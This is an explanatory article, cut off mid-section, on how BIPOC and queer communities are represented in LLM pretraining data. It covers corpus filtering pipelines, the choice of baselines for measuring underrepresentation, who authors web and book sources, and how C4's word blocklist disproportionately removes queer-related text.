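# Representation of BIPOC and queer communities in the training data of large language models

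## What does it mean to be represented in training data?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict what comes next in a passage by training on trillions of words of text. This text, called the pretraining corpus, comes mostly from the public web, with the rest from scientific papers, computer code, books and encyclopedias. A model starts with no other knowledge of the world, so researchers have asked who wrote the corpus, which people it describes, and in what terms.

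Part of that research concerns people of colour and queer people, two groups that overlap. BIPOC, a North American term, stands for Black, Indigenous and other people of colour, and usually includes Latino and Asian people. Queer covers people who are not heterosexual or not cisgender (a cisgender person identifies with the sex on their birth certificate). *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language technology and queer people, uses the word for everyone covered by the initials LGBTQIA+.

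On one imaginary web page, a Black lesbian blogs about the week her water heater broke and her wife fixed it. She never writes "Black" or "lesbian", because her readers know her. Some of her sentences are in African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many, though not all, Black Americans use. On a second imaginary page, a man demands that a public library remove its books by Black, lesbian and transgender authors. He belongs to none of those groups, and he writes in standard English without swearing. Whether either page represents Black lesbians depends first on whether it reaches the model, and then on what "represents" means.

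### From web page to model

Both pages start out in Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that supplies most open corpora. Developers process the pages differently from there, and few publish the details. The Allen Institute for AI is one that does, and its report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives counts for most stages of its pipeline.

Software first strips each page of its code, menus and advertisements, leaving the main text. A small classifier then estimates which language the text is in, and the developer sets a minimum score for keeping the page. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), an earlier open corpus from the same institute, kept pages that scored at least 0.5 for English, which removed 61.7% of the data by size. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which comes from the April 2019 snapshot, required a score of 0.99. A page that mixes English with Spanish, or with a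 lot of slang, could be kept under Dolma's threshold but removed under C4's.

Some blocklists contain web addresses, and others contain words. The pipelines behind *Olmo 3* and *CuraWeb* (2026) both use a list of addresses to remove spam and adult sites. C4's builders used a list of "bad" words and deleted every document that contained any entry on it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an audit of C4, reports that the list includes "sex". This filter would delete the blogger's whole post if she used that word once, but it would keep the opinion piece, which contains nothing on the list.

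Some developers add a toxicity classifier, a model that scores text for hate or obscenity. Soldaini and colleagues trained two of them on a public collection of toxic comments and cut every sentence that scored above a threshold. Quality filters apply a vaguer standard, keeping text that resembles a reference the developer has chosen. For Olmo 3, the reference was a mixture of instruction data, chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes scoring every web document on grammatical correctness, among other things, which matters for writers whose grammar differs from that of edited prose. Soldaini and colleagues object to the term "quality filter" because they consider the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological".

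Deduplication removes copies. If forty websites reprint the opinion piece, the forty copies may shrink to one, which helps the blogger's relative standing a little. In Olmo 3's pipeline this step comes before quality scoring, and the whole funnel looks like this:

| Stage of the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 252.6 billion |
| After address blocklist, simple rules and language filter | 38.8 billion |
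| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Filtering keeps a little over one in a hundred of the raw documents. This loss is less severe than it sounds, because the raw documents include repeated crawls of the same sites, junk and text in every language other than English. Still, each stage of filtering involves a choice about which text is worth keeping.

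The developer then mixes the web text with other sources. In Olmo 3's mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), web pages supply 76.1%, academic documents 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. *Dolma* also includes books from Project Gutenberg, but they make up 6 billion of its roughly 3 trillion tokens, and most are old because they are in the public domain. Olmo 3's developers also deliberately repeat text that their quality classifier rates highly, so documents don't all count equally in the mix.

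Only now does the model see anything. For each position in a document it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training nudges its internal numbers so as to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Formally, training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over all the tokens in the corpus. Nothing in the formula refers to authors or groups. A long document adds more terms to the sum than a short one, and a document that appears three times adds its terms three times.

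After pretraining, a model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions, sample answers and judgements about which answers are better. Users interact with the model after this stage, so counting what is in the corpus isn't enough to predict what a chatbot will write.

### Four senses of representation

Suppose both pages made it through. The blog post is text *by* a member of both groups. The opinion piece was not written by such a person, but it is text *about* the groups in the sense that a search for "lesbian" will find it, though that search will miss the blog post. Studies of bias have often blurred this difference. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that some used "racial bias" to mean prejudice expressed in a text,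 while others used it to mean bias against the text's author.

Language variety is a separate matter. A Black novelist may write every page in White Mainstream English, the variety of most edited prose, and AAL can appear in song lyrics that someone else transcribed. Queer communities also have their own vocabulary, and *SLAyiNG* (2025) is an attempt to record it in a dataset of queer slang that community members checked. A corpus could contain many encyclopedia articles on drag culture but hardly a sentence written the way drag performers talk to each other. Weber and colleagues argue that language models reproduce talk about a group but not the way its members express their identity in language.

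Representation can also mean the attitude expressed toward a group. The opinion piece adds three mentions of marginalised groups to the corpus, all hostile, which improves representation by a simple count of mentions but worsens it by almost any other standard. A developer who tries to improve representation in one sense can also worsen it in another. Deleting pages that mention lesbians in a hostile way improves the average attitude but reduces the amount of text about lesbians. If the filter is crude, it also removes text by lesbians.

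### Underrepresented compared with what?

A group is underrepresented if its share of the corpus falls below some baseline, so a claim of underrepresentation can't be true or false without one. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find that "representative" can mean typical, proportionate to a population, or wide in coverage. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) surveyed papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that about 9% asserted that their data were representative without justifying the claim.

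Most people probably take "represented" to mean that a group's share of the data matches its share of the population. The answer then depends on which population is used. People of colour are a minority in the United States but a large majority of humanity, and an English-language corpus draws on pages from around the world. Dodge and colleagues looked up where a sample of C4's pages were hosted and found 51.3% in the United States. India, which has the second-largest number of English speakers, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many. Relative to the world's English speakers, that is an enormous shortfall, though the measure is rough because a Nigerian blogger may well use an American server. These figures don't measure how well people of colour in the United States are represented relative to their share of its population.

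A second baseline is a community's share of internet users. This seems fairer to the people who build corpora, who can't collect what nobody has posted. But it hides earlier exclusion, because poor internet access lowers a community's expected share and so shrinks its measured shortfall. People who use the web also don't necessarily write the parts of it that get into a corpus. The largest single source in C4 is Google's patent site, and Dodge and colleagues found little overlap between the corpus's top 25 websites and the 25 most visited websites.

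The third baseline is what people use models for. *Representation Matters* (2021), a study of how to divide training data among subgroups, derives what the data must contain from the objectives of the whole system. On that view, if queer people ask chatbots for advice about health or relationships unusually often, a corpus in which their share of text on those subjects matched their share of the population would still contain too little of it. Good figures on this kind of use are hard to find. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) reports a survey of about 73 LGBTQ+ people, who answered in English. The survey can show that such use exists, but the sample is too small and limited to show how common it is.

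Whether a group counts as underrepresented can depend on the baseline. A group might make up 10% of a country's population, 6% of its internet users and 15% of the people asking a chatbot about some illness, and have written 7% of the relevant text. It is then underrepresented relative to its share of the population, overrepresented relative to its share of internet users, and represented at less than half its share of the people asking about the illness. For a product that people rely on, data on the third baseline seem too limited to settle much yet, so most claims about scarcity rest on population share, explicitly or implicitly.

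Shares can also mislead because a group with a tiny share may still have supplied a lot of text. One tenth of one percent of Olmo 3's mix would be about 5.9 billion tokens, more than twice what the mix takes from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Testing whether that is enough for a model to learn from requires experiments.

### Two kinds of harm

Researchers usually divide the possible harms into two types. Under the definitions Blodgett and colleagues adopt, an allocational harm arises when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between social groups. An employer's screening model would cause this type of harm if it ranked an applicant lower because her cover letter contained AAL. A representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists.

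*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington et al., 2025) divides representational harms into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. Its example of erasure is the sentence "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing", which makes the range of human sexualities look simpler than it is. Erasure can also happen by omission, as when a chatbot asked for ten love stories writes all ten about a man and a woman. This is hard to detect because each story is unobjectionable on its own.

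Researchers differ on whether absence from a corpus is an allocational or a representational harm. Dodge and colleagues call the removal of minority text an allocational harm, arguing that models will then work badly for the people concerned and shut them out of benefits such as translation and search. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a study of filters in 55 technical reports, also classes underrepresentation as allocational. It cites Blodgett and colleagues for the distinction, but they class failure to recognise a group as representational. It seems clearer to treat leaving a group out as a representational harm, and to add an allocational one only if somebody then gets a worse service or loses a job. The allocational harm needs its own evidence, which researchers seldom collect. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues reviewed, 30 gave allocational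 harm as a motivation and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

### Counting people whom nobody recorded

Web pages almost never come with a record of the author's race or sexuality. Dodge and colleagues consider trying to determine these traits both infeasible and ethically questionable. A file that linked millions of blog posts to their authors' probable sexuality would help anyone who wanted to out or persecute them. In every audit, researchers therefore count a proxy and hope that it tracks the people of interest.

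The most common proxy for representation is a list of identity terms. *Theories of “Sexuality” in Natural Language Processing Bias Research* (Hobbs, 2025) reviewed 55 papers that measure bias about sexuality and found that 40 relied on such a list. These lists find text about groups but give little information about who wrote it. They also miss much of the text about majority groups, because writers rarely mention, for example, that a man is straight. Raw counts of "gay" and "straight" therefore don't measure how much text is about gay people relative to straight people.

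Auditors use dialect classifiers to identify language variety, but the accuracy of these classifiers is disputed. Stranisci and Hardmeier instead picked out the names of people in web pages and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. This works for people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, such as a senator or a singer.

These methods could miss the blogger's post. It contains no identity term, and neither she nor her wife is in Wikidata. A dialect classifier might detect a few of her sentences, or it might label the whole post based on the rest, which is more standard. The opinion piece counts as coverage of every group it attacks. An auditor who counted only identity terms would record the hostile article as the corpus's coverage of Black lesbians and leave out the blog post.

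The choice of proxy also determines which groups can appear in the results. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 with 22 patterns covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion together, while the questionnaire in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) names eleven identities for gender alone and lets people tick several. Only 16 of the papers that Hobbs read included asexual or aromantic people, who feel little or no sexual or romantic attraction. Some definitions of queer include intersex people, such as the one in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026), which mentions sexual characteristics. However, *Sociocultural Considerations in Monitoring Anti-LGBTQ+ Content on Social Media* (2024) lists intersex people among those whom language-technology research often excludes, along with Indigenous forms of gender and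 sexuality.

Research on race also has gaps. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) examined 79 papers that mention race or racism and concluded that the field had barely explored the subject. The dialect model in the C4 audit has categories for African American, Hispanic-aligned and White-aligned English, plus an "other" category that its makers first meant for Asian-aligned English. It has no category for Indigenous people. Most studies also examine one trait at a time, so even an audit that found the blogger would probably count her as Black in one table and as a lesbian in another.

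## Whose writing reaches the web and book collections?

The best evidence on who wrote a corpus comes from studies of its sources, because nobody can identify writers' race or sexuality from the text alone. Researchers have surveyed Wikipedia's editors, newsrooms and publishing houses, and have counted published novelists. The evidence on race is fairly consistent, with Black and Hispanic people underrepresented among writers and editors at most of these sources relative to their share of the population. There is less evidence on sexuality, and some of it suggests that queer people are overrepresented.

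### What a crawler can reach

Common Crawl holds only a sample of the web. Its crawler finds pages by following links, so it will probably miss a page that nobody links to. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive has more than 300 billion pages and gains 3 to 5 billion a month. Blogspot and WordPress were among its most frequent domains in December 2025, alongside Wikipedia and eBay. A person who writes on a public blog therefore has a fair chance of being included.

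She has almost no chance if she tells the same story on a platform that requires a login. Common Crawl leaves such pages out, and a lot of social media with them. That matters for race because Americans of different races favour different platforms, as Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, found for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation:

| Share of US adults, 2025 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian (English speakers) |
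|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use Instagram | 45% | 54% | 62% | 58% |
| Use YouTube daily | 41% | 56% | 61% | 70% |
| Use TikTok daily | 19% | 31% | 38% | 17% |
| Use X daily | 9% | 13% | 12% | 10% |
| Use Facebook daily | 54% | 44% | 55% | 48% |

Black and Hispanic adults use Instagram, YouTube and TikTok more than White adults do. These platforms contribute little to a text corpus, because much of Instagram is behind a login and most YouTube and TikTok posts are video. Facebook is an exception, since much of its content is also behind a login but Black adults use it less than any other group does. On balance, these gaps probably lower the share of text by Black and Hispanic Americans. They may also reduce the amount of informal AAL, which people are more likely to write to friends than on a company website. The size of either effect can't be estimated from the survey, which covered who uses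 each platform but not how much they write there.

The location of a crawled page's server gives a rough clue to who wrote the page. Dodge and colleagues based their hosting figures for C4 on a sample of 175,000 addresses. Those figures work out to about 90,000 pages in the United States, or roughly half the sample, compared with 3,000 in India, 90 in the Philippines, 54 in Pakistan and 27 in Nigeria, the four countries with the most English speakers after the United States.

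The count of twenty-seven pages almost certainly understates what Nigerians wrote, since Nigerian sites may use foreign servers. Dodge and colleagues also looked at web addresses, which don't depend on server location, and found that the endings reserved for some English-speaking countries were less common, while Russia's ".ru" made the top 25. So the shortfall is probably real, but the hosting figures exaggerate it by an unknown amount.

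C4 also contains machine-translated text by people in Asia. Its largest source is Google's patent site, which uses software to translate foreign patents into English. More than a tenth of the patents in the corpus come from patent offices that require a language other than English, such as Japan's. A Japanese engineer's patent may well be in C4, but the model learns the translation software's English rather than the way she writes.

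Site owners can also block crawlers by listing them in a file called robots.txt, which well-behaved crawlers obey. The effect on representation depends on which sites do this. If large newspapers block crawlers, the share of text by their mostly White staff falls and the share from small blogs rises. If a queer forum blocks them to protect its members from harassment, later corpora lose first-hand writing that articles about queer people can't replace. Blocking doesn't remove existing copies, so a page that Common Crawl saved in 2019 can stay in C4 after its author blocks crawlers.

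### Selection by Reddit votes

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, only on pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, because it wanted better text than a raw crawl offers. OpenAI did not release this corpus, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied an open replica, OpenWebText, in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* They found that 1% of its 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents.

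That 1% is about 3,100 sites. The ten largest were the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post, the New York Times, Reuters, the Huffington Post, CNN, Canada's CBC, the Daily Mail and Disney's go.com. Together they supplied about 10.6% of the documents. All ten are British, American or Canadian, and none is primarily a Black, Indigenous or queer outlet. The concentration is less severe when counted by author rather than by domain, because Tumblr, Blogspot and Medium were also among the most common sites and each hosts many writers, including queer bloggers who would not have had a newspaper column.

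Reddit's voters came from a user base that in 2016 was 71% male and 59% aged 18 to 29, according to figures cited by Gururangan and colleagues. Gottfried and Park found that 26% of American adults used the site by 2025. Men and people under 30 were still more likely to use it. About four in ten college graduates did, compared with 15% of adults with a high school diploma or less.

Among American adults, Reddit use varies less by race than by gender. Pew Research Center's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit* reports, in a table whose totals match Pew's 2021 survey, that 17% of White adults, 17% of Black adults and 14% of Hispanic adults used Reddit, compared with 23% of men and 12% of women. These figures cover only Americans, and the users who post links and vote on them may differ from those who only read.

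A vote threshold could filter out pages on minority subjects even with a balanced set of voters. Suppose 50 people see a link, and each upvotes it if the subject interests them. If each person has a 5% chance of being interested, the page gets the three votes it needs about 46% of the time, but if the chance is 1%, it gets them only about 1.4% of the time. A fivefold difference in interest therefore produces a more than thirtyfold difference in the chance of selection.

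If someone instead posts the link to a subreddit (a Reddit forum on one topic) where half of the 50 readers are interested, the page almost always gets through. A minority subject can therefore do better with an active forum of its own than if it depends on general ones. But Gururangan and colleagues found that OpenWebText's links tended to appear on the busiest general forums, such as those for politics and world news. Real voting is also more complicated than in this example, since people vote links down or copy other voters.

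Before the blogger's post can get any upvotes, somebody has to link to it on Reddit, and people seldom do that with a story about a water heater. The opinion piece about the library is more likely to be linked and upvoted. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that viral media tend to provoke awe, anger or anxiety. An upvote doesn't have to mean agreement, so the link might get votes both from readers who wanted the books gone and from readers who were appalled and wanted others to see it.

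Reddit users have continued to influence training data since GPT-2, whose training pages were drawn from links posted on Reddit. To filter the web for GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier that favoured pages resembling its reference sources, which included pages selected in the same way. Olmo 3's quality filter also used answers from Reddit as a reference.

### Encyclopedia editors and journalists

Wikipedia makes up a tiny part of a modern corpus, but developers often use it as their model of good text. Anyone can edit it, but its editors in the United States are disproportionately White, according to a 2024 survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) compares the results with census figures. Black people made up 3% of American editors and 14.2% of the population, Hispanic people 3.2% and 19.5%, and White people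 80.3% and 71%. Wiki Education recruits students to fill such gaps, so it has a reason to draw attention to them, but its figures come from the Wikimedia survey and the census.

Worldwide, 80% of editors identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, and they could choose more than one answer. The gender-diverse share is probably higher than in the general population. Wiki Education gives no figure for sexual orientation.

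Wikipedia's coverage seems to follow the interests of the people who edit it, although editors can write about people unlike themselves. The ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often are seven American presidents, two figures from Christianity, and Queen Victoria, according to Gururangan and colleagues. Wiki Education notes that being Black doesn't make someone an expert on African American literature, so it recruits through university courses on particular subjects. Organised effort can slowly change coverage, and ten years of it raised women's share of the biographies from under 16% to 20%.

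Wikipedia expects its editors to cite published sources such as newspapers and books, so an imbalance in newsrooms enters the corpus twice, through news articles and again through Wikipedia. Gururangan and colleagues cite figures from 2018, when people of colour were 37% of the American population, 17% of newsroom staff and 13% of newsroom leaders.

Newer figures cover only top editors. *Race and leadership in the news media 2025* (Ross Arguedas, Mukherjee and Nielsen, 2025) examines 100 major outlets in Brazil, Germany, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People of colour held 17% of the 70 top editorships, but made up an average of 44% of the population across the five countries. Their share of editorships had fallen by six percentage points in a year, which is only about four people in a group of about 70. Their share was below their share of the population in all five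 countries, which is more telling than the one-year drop.

The top editor's race is a poor indicator of who wrote the articles. The factsheet found no simple relationship between a country's share of journalists of colour and its share of top editors of colour. A more diverse newsroom also doesn't necessarily add more varied English to the corpus, because house style guides push every reporter towards the same formal prose. Hiring more Black reporters would add text by Black authors, and perhaps better coverage of Black communities, but hardly any AAL outside quotations.

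Non-Western outlets appear in web corpora. Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, is one of the 25 largest sources in C4, but it can afford a large English-language website, which a community newspaper usually can't.

### How developers assembled their book collections

Most language models also learn from books. Developers have mainly obtained these by downloading free books, copying pirated ones, or using those whose copyright has expired.

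BookCorpus is the best-known collection of free books. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it in the mid-2010s by downloading books of at least 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own ebooks. Google used it to train BERT, and OpenAI used it to train its early GPT models. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), an audit of American English in training text, still lists it among six widely used corpora. At 1.28 billion tokens, BookCorpus is tiny by current standards. RefinedWeb, a web corpus in the same audit, has 600 billion.

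The builders of BookCorpus described its books in a few sentences. Years later, Bandy and Vincent obtained the files and wrote the missing datasheet, a standard set of questions and answers about a dataset's origin and contents, in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021). They found that the 11,038 supposed books included only 7,185 different ones, some in as many as five copies. Romance made up 26.1% of the files, compared with 16.0% of books listed on Smashwords in 2021. Fantasy was second at 13.6%, and 600 files were in a folder for vampire books.

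A fair number of these books are explicit. One romance that Bandy and Vincent describe carries a warning about sexual content, profanity, drug use and violence, and is tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female" on Smashwords. They worry that a model trained on many such books would reproduce the same gender stereotypes unprompted. They don't test this, and they note that more work is needed to find out how much of BookCorpus contains such material.

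Bandy and Vincent could say little about who wrote the books in BookCorpus, because the dataset doesn't record authors' names in any structured way, let alone their race or sexuality. They estimated that there were about 3,490 authors, but they swapped two digits of the book count, and the corrected figure is about 3,200. A few prolific writers probably wrote most of the text, since the top tenth of authors by word count wrote 59% of the words in the free books on Smashwords in 2021. Self-publishing lets writers bypass the editors and agents who might have turned them down, so BookCorpus could be more diverse than a bookshop, but it could also be less diverse, and the datasheet doesn't establish which.

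Books3, part of a 2020 open corpus called the Pile, contains about 200,000 books that appear to come from a file-sharing download of copyrighted ebooks. In a preliminary analysis, Gururangan and colleagues found that its most common authors are American and British writers such as Danielle Steel and L. Ron Hubbard, especially writers of romance, mysteries and children's books.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues, 2025) uses a corpus of 593 novels from American bestseller lists between 1950 and 2019. The novelists were mostly White and mostly heterosexual. The study found 59% of the titles from the 1950s in Books3, rising to 92% for the 1990s and 2000s. Books3 therefore includes most of the popular fiction of the period, but this is weak evidence about the collection as a whole, because the overlap is about 460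 books, or roughly a quarter of one percent of Books3.

Copying pirated books has since become legally risky. A US court ruled that fair use did not justify Anthropic's use of them, though *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* notes that buying the books would have avoided the problem. A rich developer can therefore still train on recent novels, which reflect whatever progress publishers have made. This is harder for a project that wants to give its corpus away. Open collections such as the Common Pile and Common Corpus aim to include only text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, so their books tend to be old.

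### Who gets published

Richard Jean So, a literary scholar, and the journalist Gus Wezerek looked up the race of authors published by major American publishers between 1950 and 2018. White authors wrote 95% of the books, according to Ho (2021), *The History of Publishing Is a History of Racial Inequality*. For 2018 alone the figure was 89%, according to The Nation, where So discussed the work. The count covers American fiction, as PEN America's *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) notes, so it leaves out history, memoir and textbooks.

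The size of this shortfall again depends on the baseline. According to PEN America, a writers' organisation that campaigns for free expression, people of colour make up about 42% of the American population but only about a quarter of adults who read regularly. Their share of authors is far below both figures. Using regular readers as the baseline may also hide earlier exclusion, since people who seldom find themselves in novels have less reason to read them.

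Representation in publishing has since improved. So and Dan Sinykin, another literary scholar, later counted novels from four of the largest publishers for The Atlantic. Publishers Lunch, a trade newsletter, reports that authors of colour wrote 16% of them in 2023, up from under a tenth in 2019, and that Black authors wrote 9%. Children's publishing has changed more, at least in subject matter. Dickinson, in *CCBC's Diversity Statistics show promising growth in diverse children's books in 2024*, reports that 51% of that year's titles had significant BIPOC content, the first time the share had passed half. That figure includes books by White authors.

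Most of these gains came too late for Books3, which dates from 2020 or earlier. Even a developer who bought every new novel would add only a few years of more diverse books to a collection that mostly reflects earlier decades.

Publishing staff choose which manuscripts become books. The best figures on the diversity of these staff come from *The 2023 Lee & Low Diversity Baseline Survey Results*, published by the children's publisher Lee & Low Books. The survey went to 24,020 people at publishers, review journals and literary agencies across North America, and 8,644 answered.

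| Group | White | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 72.5% | 68.7% |
| Executives and board members | 76.7% | 79.6% |
| Editorial staff | 71.6% | 65.2% |
| Literary agents | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Interns | 36.2% | 37.9% |

Black respondents were 5.3% of the total, and Hispanic respondents were 4.6%, down from 6% in 2019. Native Americans and members of Canada's First Nations together were 0.1%, or about nine people. The White share had fallen from 79% in 2015, but much of the change came from people who identified as biracial or multiracial, and different companies took part each time. The makeup of the interns suggests that the workforce could change if publishers keep them, though internships are short and often don't lead to jobs.

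The survey gives little evidence that queer people are scarce in publishing. Bisexual and pansexual respondents were 14% of the total, gay respondents 4%, asexual respondents 3.8% and lesbian respondents 3%, or about a quarter altogether. Only 36% of staff answered, and queer employees may have been more likely than others to respond to a diversity survey. But even if all the nonrespondents were straight, these respondents would still be about 9% of the people who received it. The proportion of straight respondents fell from 88% in 2015 to 68.7% in 2023, so fast that some of the change must come from who took part and how willing they were to disclose their sexuality.

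Figures on staff don't describe authors, and good figures on authors' sexuality are harder to find. Madhusudan and colleagues classified the bestselling authors they studied, but such a classification can only use what authors made public, and a gay novelist in 1955 had strong reasons to keep quiet. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the usual sources underrepresent people with "non-dominant gender, sexual, or racial identities". Their figures support this for gender and race. The claim is also plausible for sexuality, especially in older books, but there is much less evidence for it.

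Lee & Low's next survey of publishing staff was due in 2026, but the company has postponed it indefinitely to concentrate on fighting book bans in American schools. In *How Book Bans Led to the Postponement of the Diversity Baseline Survey*, Low, the company's publisher, describes schools that have frozen their purchases and cancelled visits by authors. One of these authors, David Bowles, says that schools began telling him in 2023 not to mention anything LGBTQ. If the books targeted by bans stop selling, publishers will presumably take on fewer like them, and future corpora will contain less of this writing.

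### Old books and their attitudes

American copyright in a published book generally lasts 95 years, so in 2026 the public domain includes books published through 1930, plus some later ones whose owners let the copyright lapse. In 1930, segregation was law across the American South, and every state criminalized sex between men. Most published writing about Black, Indigenous or queer people was by outsiders, and much of it assumed that these groups were inferior. A corpus that includes these books also includes those opinions, often in polished, grammatical prose that can pass a quality filter.

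Librarians of the period decided which published books to buy and keep, so scans of a library's collection made a century later reflect their choices as well as the publishers'.

The vocabulary of these books also makes them hard to audit. Writers in 1920 used "colored" and "Negro" for Black people and "invert" for gay people, and the word "transgender" dates from the 1960s. A search for today's identity terms will therefore miss many references to these groups. It will also produce false matches, since "gay" usually meant cheerful.

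The public domain includes a few books by Black and queer writers among its tens of thousands. W. E. B. Du Bois's *The Souls of Black Folk*, Langston Hughes's *The Weary Blues* and Nella Larsen's *Passing* are free to copy in the United States. So is Radclyffe Hall's lesbian novel *The Well of Loneliness*, which an English court ordered destroyed in 1928.

Attitudes in later fiction also changed from decade to decade, and Madhusudan and colleagues found that models they trained further on one decade's bestsellers reproduced that decade's attitudes. Dodge and colleagues estimate that 92% of the pages in C4, a web corpus, date from 2011 to 2019. In a corpus that mixes web pages with public-domain books, most text about gay people will be recent web text, so the old books' attitudes may have little influence. Those attitudes would matter more if a developer repeated the books in training because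 the books seemed well written.

### Romance and fan fiction

Queer themes could be common in some corpora even if queer authors are scarce in others. Fan fiction, in which amateurs write new stories about existing characters, is well known for love stories between men. Large amounts of it are free to read online, and some stories are longer than most novels. Self-published romance also has active gay and lesbian subgenres. A model's training data could therefore include thousands of love stories about two men, even if few came from bestsellers.

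The size of this effect is hard to judge from the available audits of books. BookCorpus sorts its files into sixteen genres, none of which is queer fiction, so a lesbian vampire romance could be under "Romance" or "Vampires". Bandy and Vincent did not count queer themes in their audit. Someone with the files could make a rough start by looking for plot details, such as two women marrying, since a search for identity terms alone would miss many of these novels.

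Even a high count would show only that the corpus has plenty of text about queer people. Women write much of the romance between men, for an audience that includes many women, and their stories may not resemble gay men's accounts of their own lives. The themes are also uneven, so a corpus could contain many stories about men falling in love but very little about transgender people at work or lesbians in old age.

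Filters are also more likely to remove romance than most other writing, because so much of it is explicit. Bandy and Vincent checked BookCorpus against the same list of "bad" words that C4's builders used, and found 984,028 sentences with at least one match. That is 1.3% of the sentences, but an average of 89 per file. C4's rule deletes a whole document for a single match, so it would keep few of these novels.

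## What do blocklists and toxicity filters remove?

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues at Google built C4 to train a language model called T5. Their paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), introduced C4's rule of deleting any document that contains a word on a blocklist. Most of the novels in BookCorpus would fail this rule.

### A list made for a search box

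The list came from Shutterstock, a stock photography company, which wanted to keep obscene searches out of the suggestions its website makes as people type. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) admits that the choice of words is subjective and gives the test as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is sensible for search suggestions, because a customer who wants nude photographs can still type the word. It's much too strict for training data, since plenty of worthwhile writing concerns things that nobody wants a website to suggest.

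Orr (2023), in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, interviewed one of C4's creators about the decision to use a public blocklist. Nine engineers were developing T5, and none of them was responsible for the dataset. They were reluctant to decide for themselves what counted as good web content, and Google wouldn't let them release an exclusion list of their own. Using an existing public list avoided both problems. The creator called it "the best bad option" and said the team had somewhat expected it to remove text about marginalised people, though they hadn't intended this.

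The rule is hardest on long documents. If a fraction p of all words is on the list, and these words are scattered at random, a document of n words survives with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With one listed word in every 10,000, a 300-word post survives 97% of the time. An 80,000-word novel survives about once in 3,000 tries. Real obscenities cluster in certain documents, so a long, clean document does better than the formula predicts, but C4's totals show the same tendency. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with a version that skipped only the blocklist:

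| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion |

C4's blocklist removed about 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the deleted documents were longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens versus about 430 for those kept. C4's other cleaning rules removed far more, cutting 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million, but the audit didn't examine which groups those rules affected.

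The filter also seems to have missed some listed words. Orr cites a Washington Post count of more than 72,000 uses of "swastika" in C4, although the word is on the list and the rule should have removed every use. Orr doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### What the C4 audit found

Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the documents that the list had excluded and used software to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the rest consisted of hate speech, but others dealt with medicine, law, religion, gaming and infant care. The list therefore removed a lot that its users never meant to remove.

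The audit then measured which groups the list affected most. For each of 22 search patterns for identity terms, Dodge and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the term and removal. PMI compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(term, removed) = log₂ [ P(term and removed) / (P(term) × P(removed)) ]

Take 1,000 imaginary pages, of which the list removes 76, roughly C4's real rate. Suppose 20 of the pages mention "lesbian" and the list removes 8 of those. The ratio is 0.008 / (0.02 × 0.076), or about 5.3, which gives a PMI of 2.4. If 50 pages mention "Christian" and the list removes 4 of them, the ratio is 1.05 and the PMI is 0.07. Zero means that pages with the term disappear exactly as often as pages in general. (The choice of logarithm changes the scale but not the ranking.)

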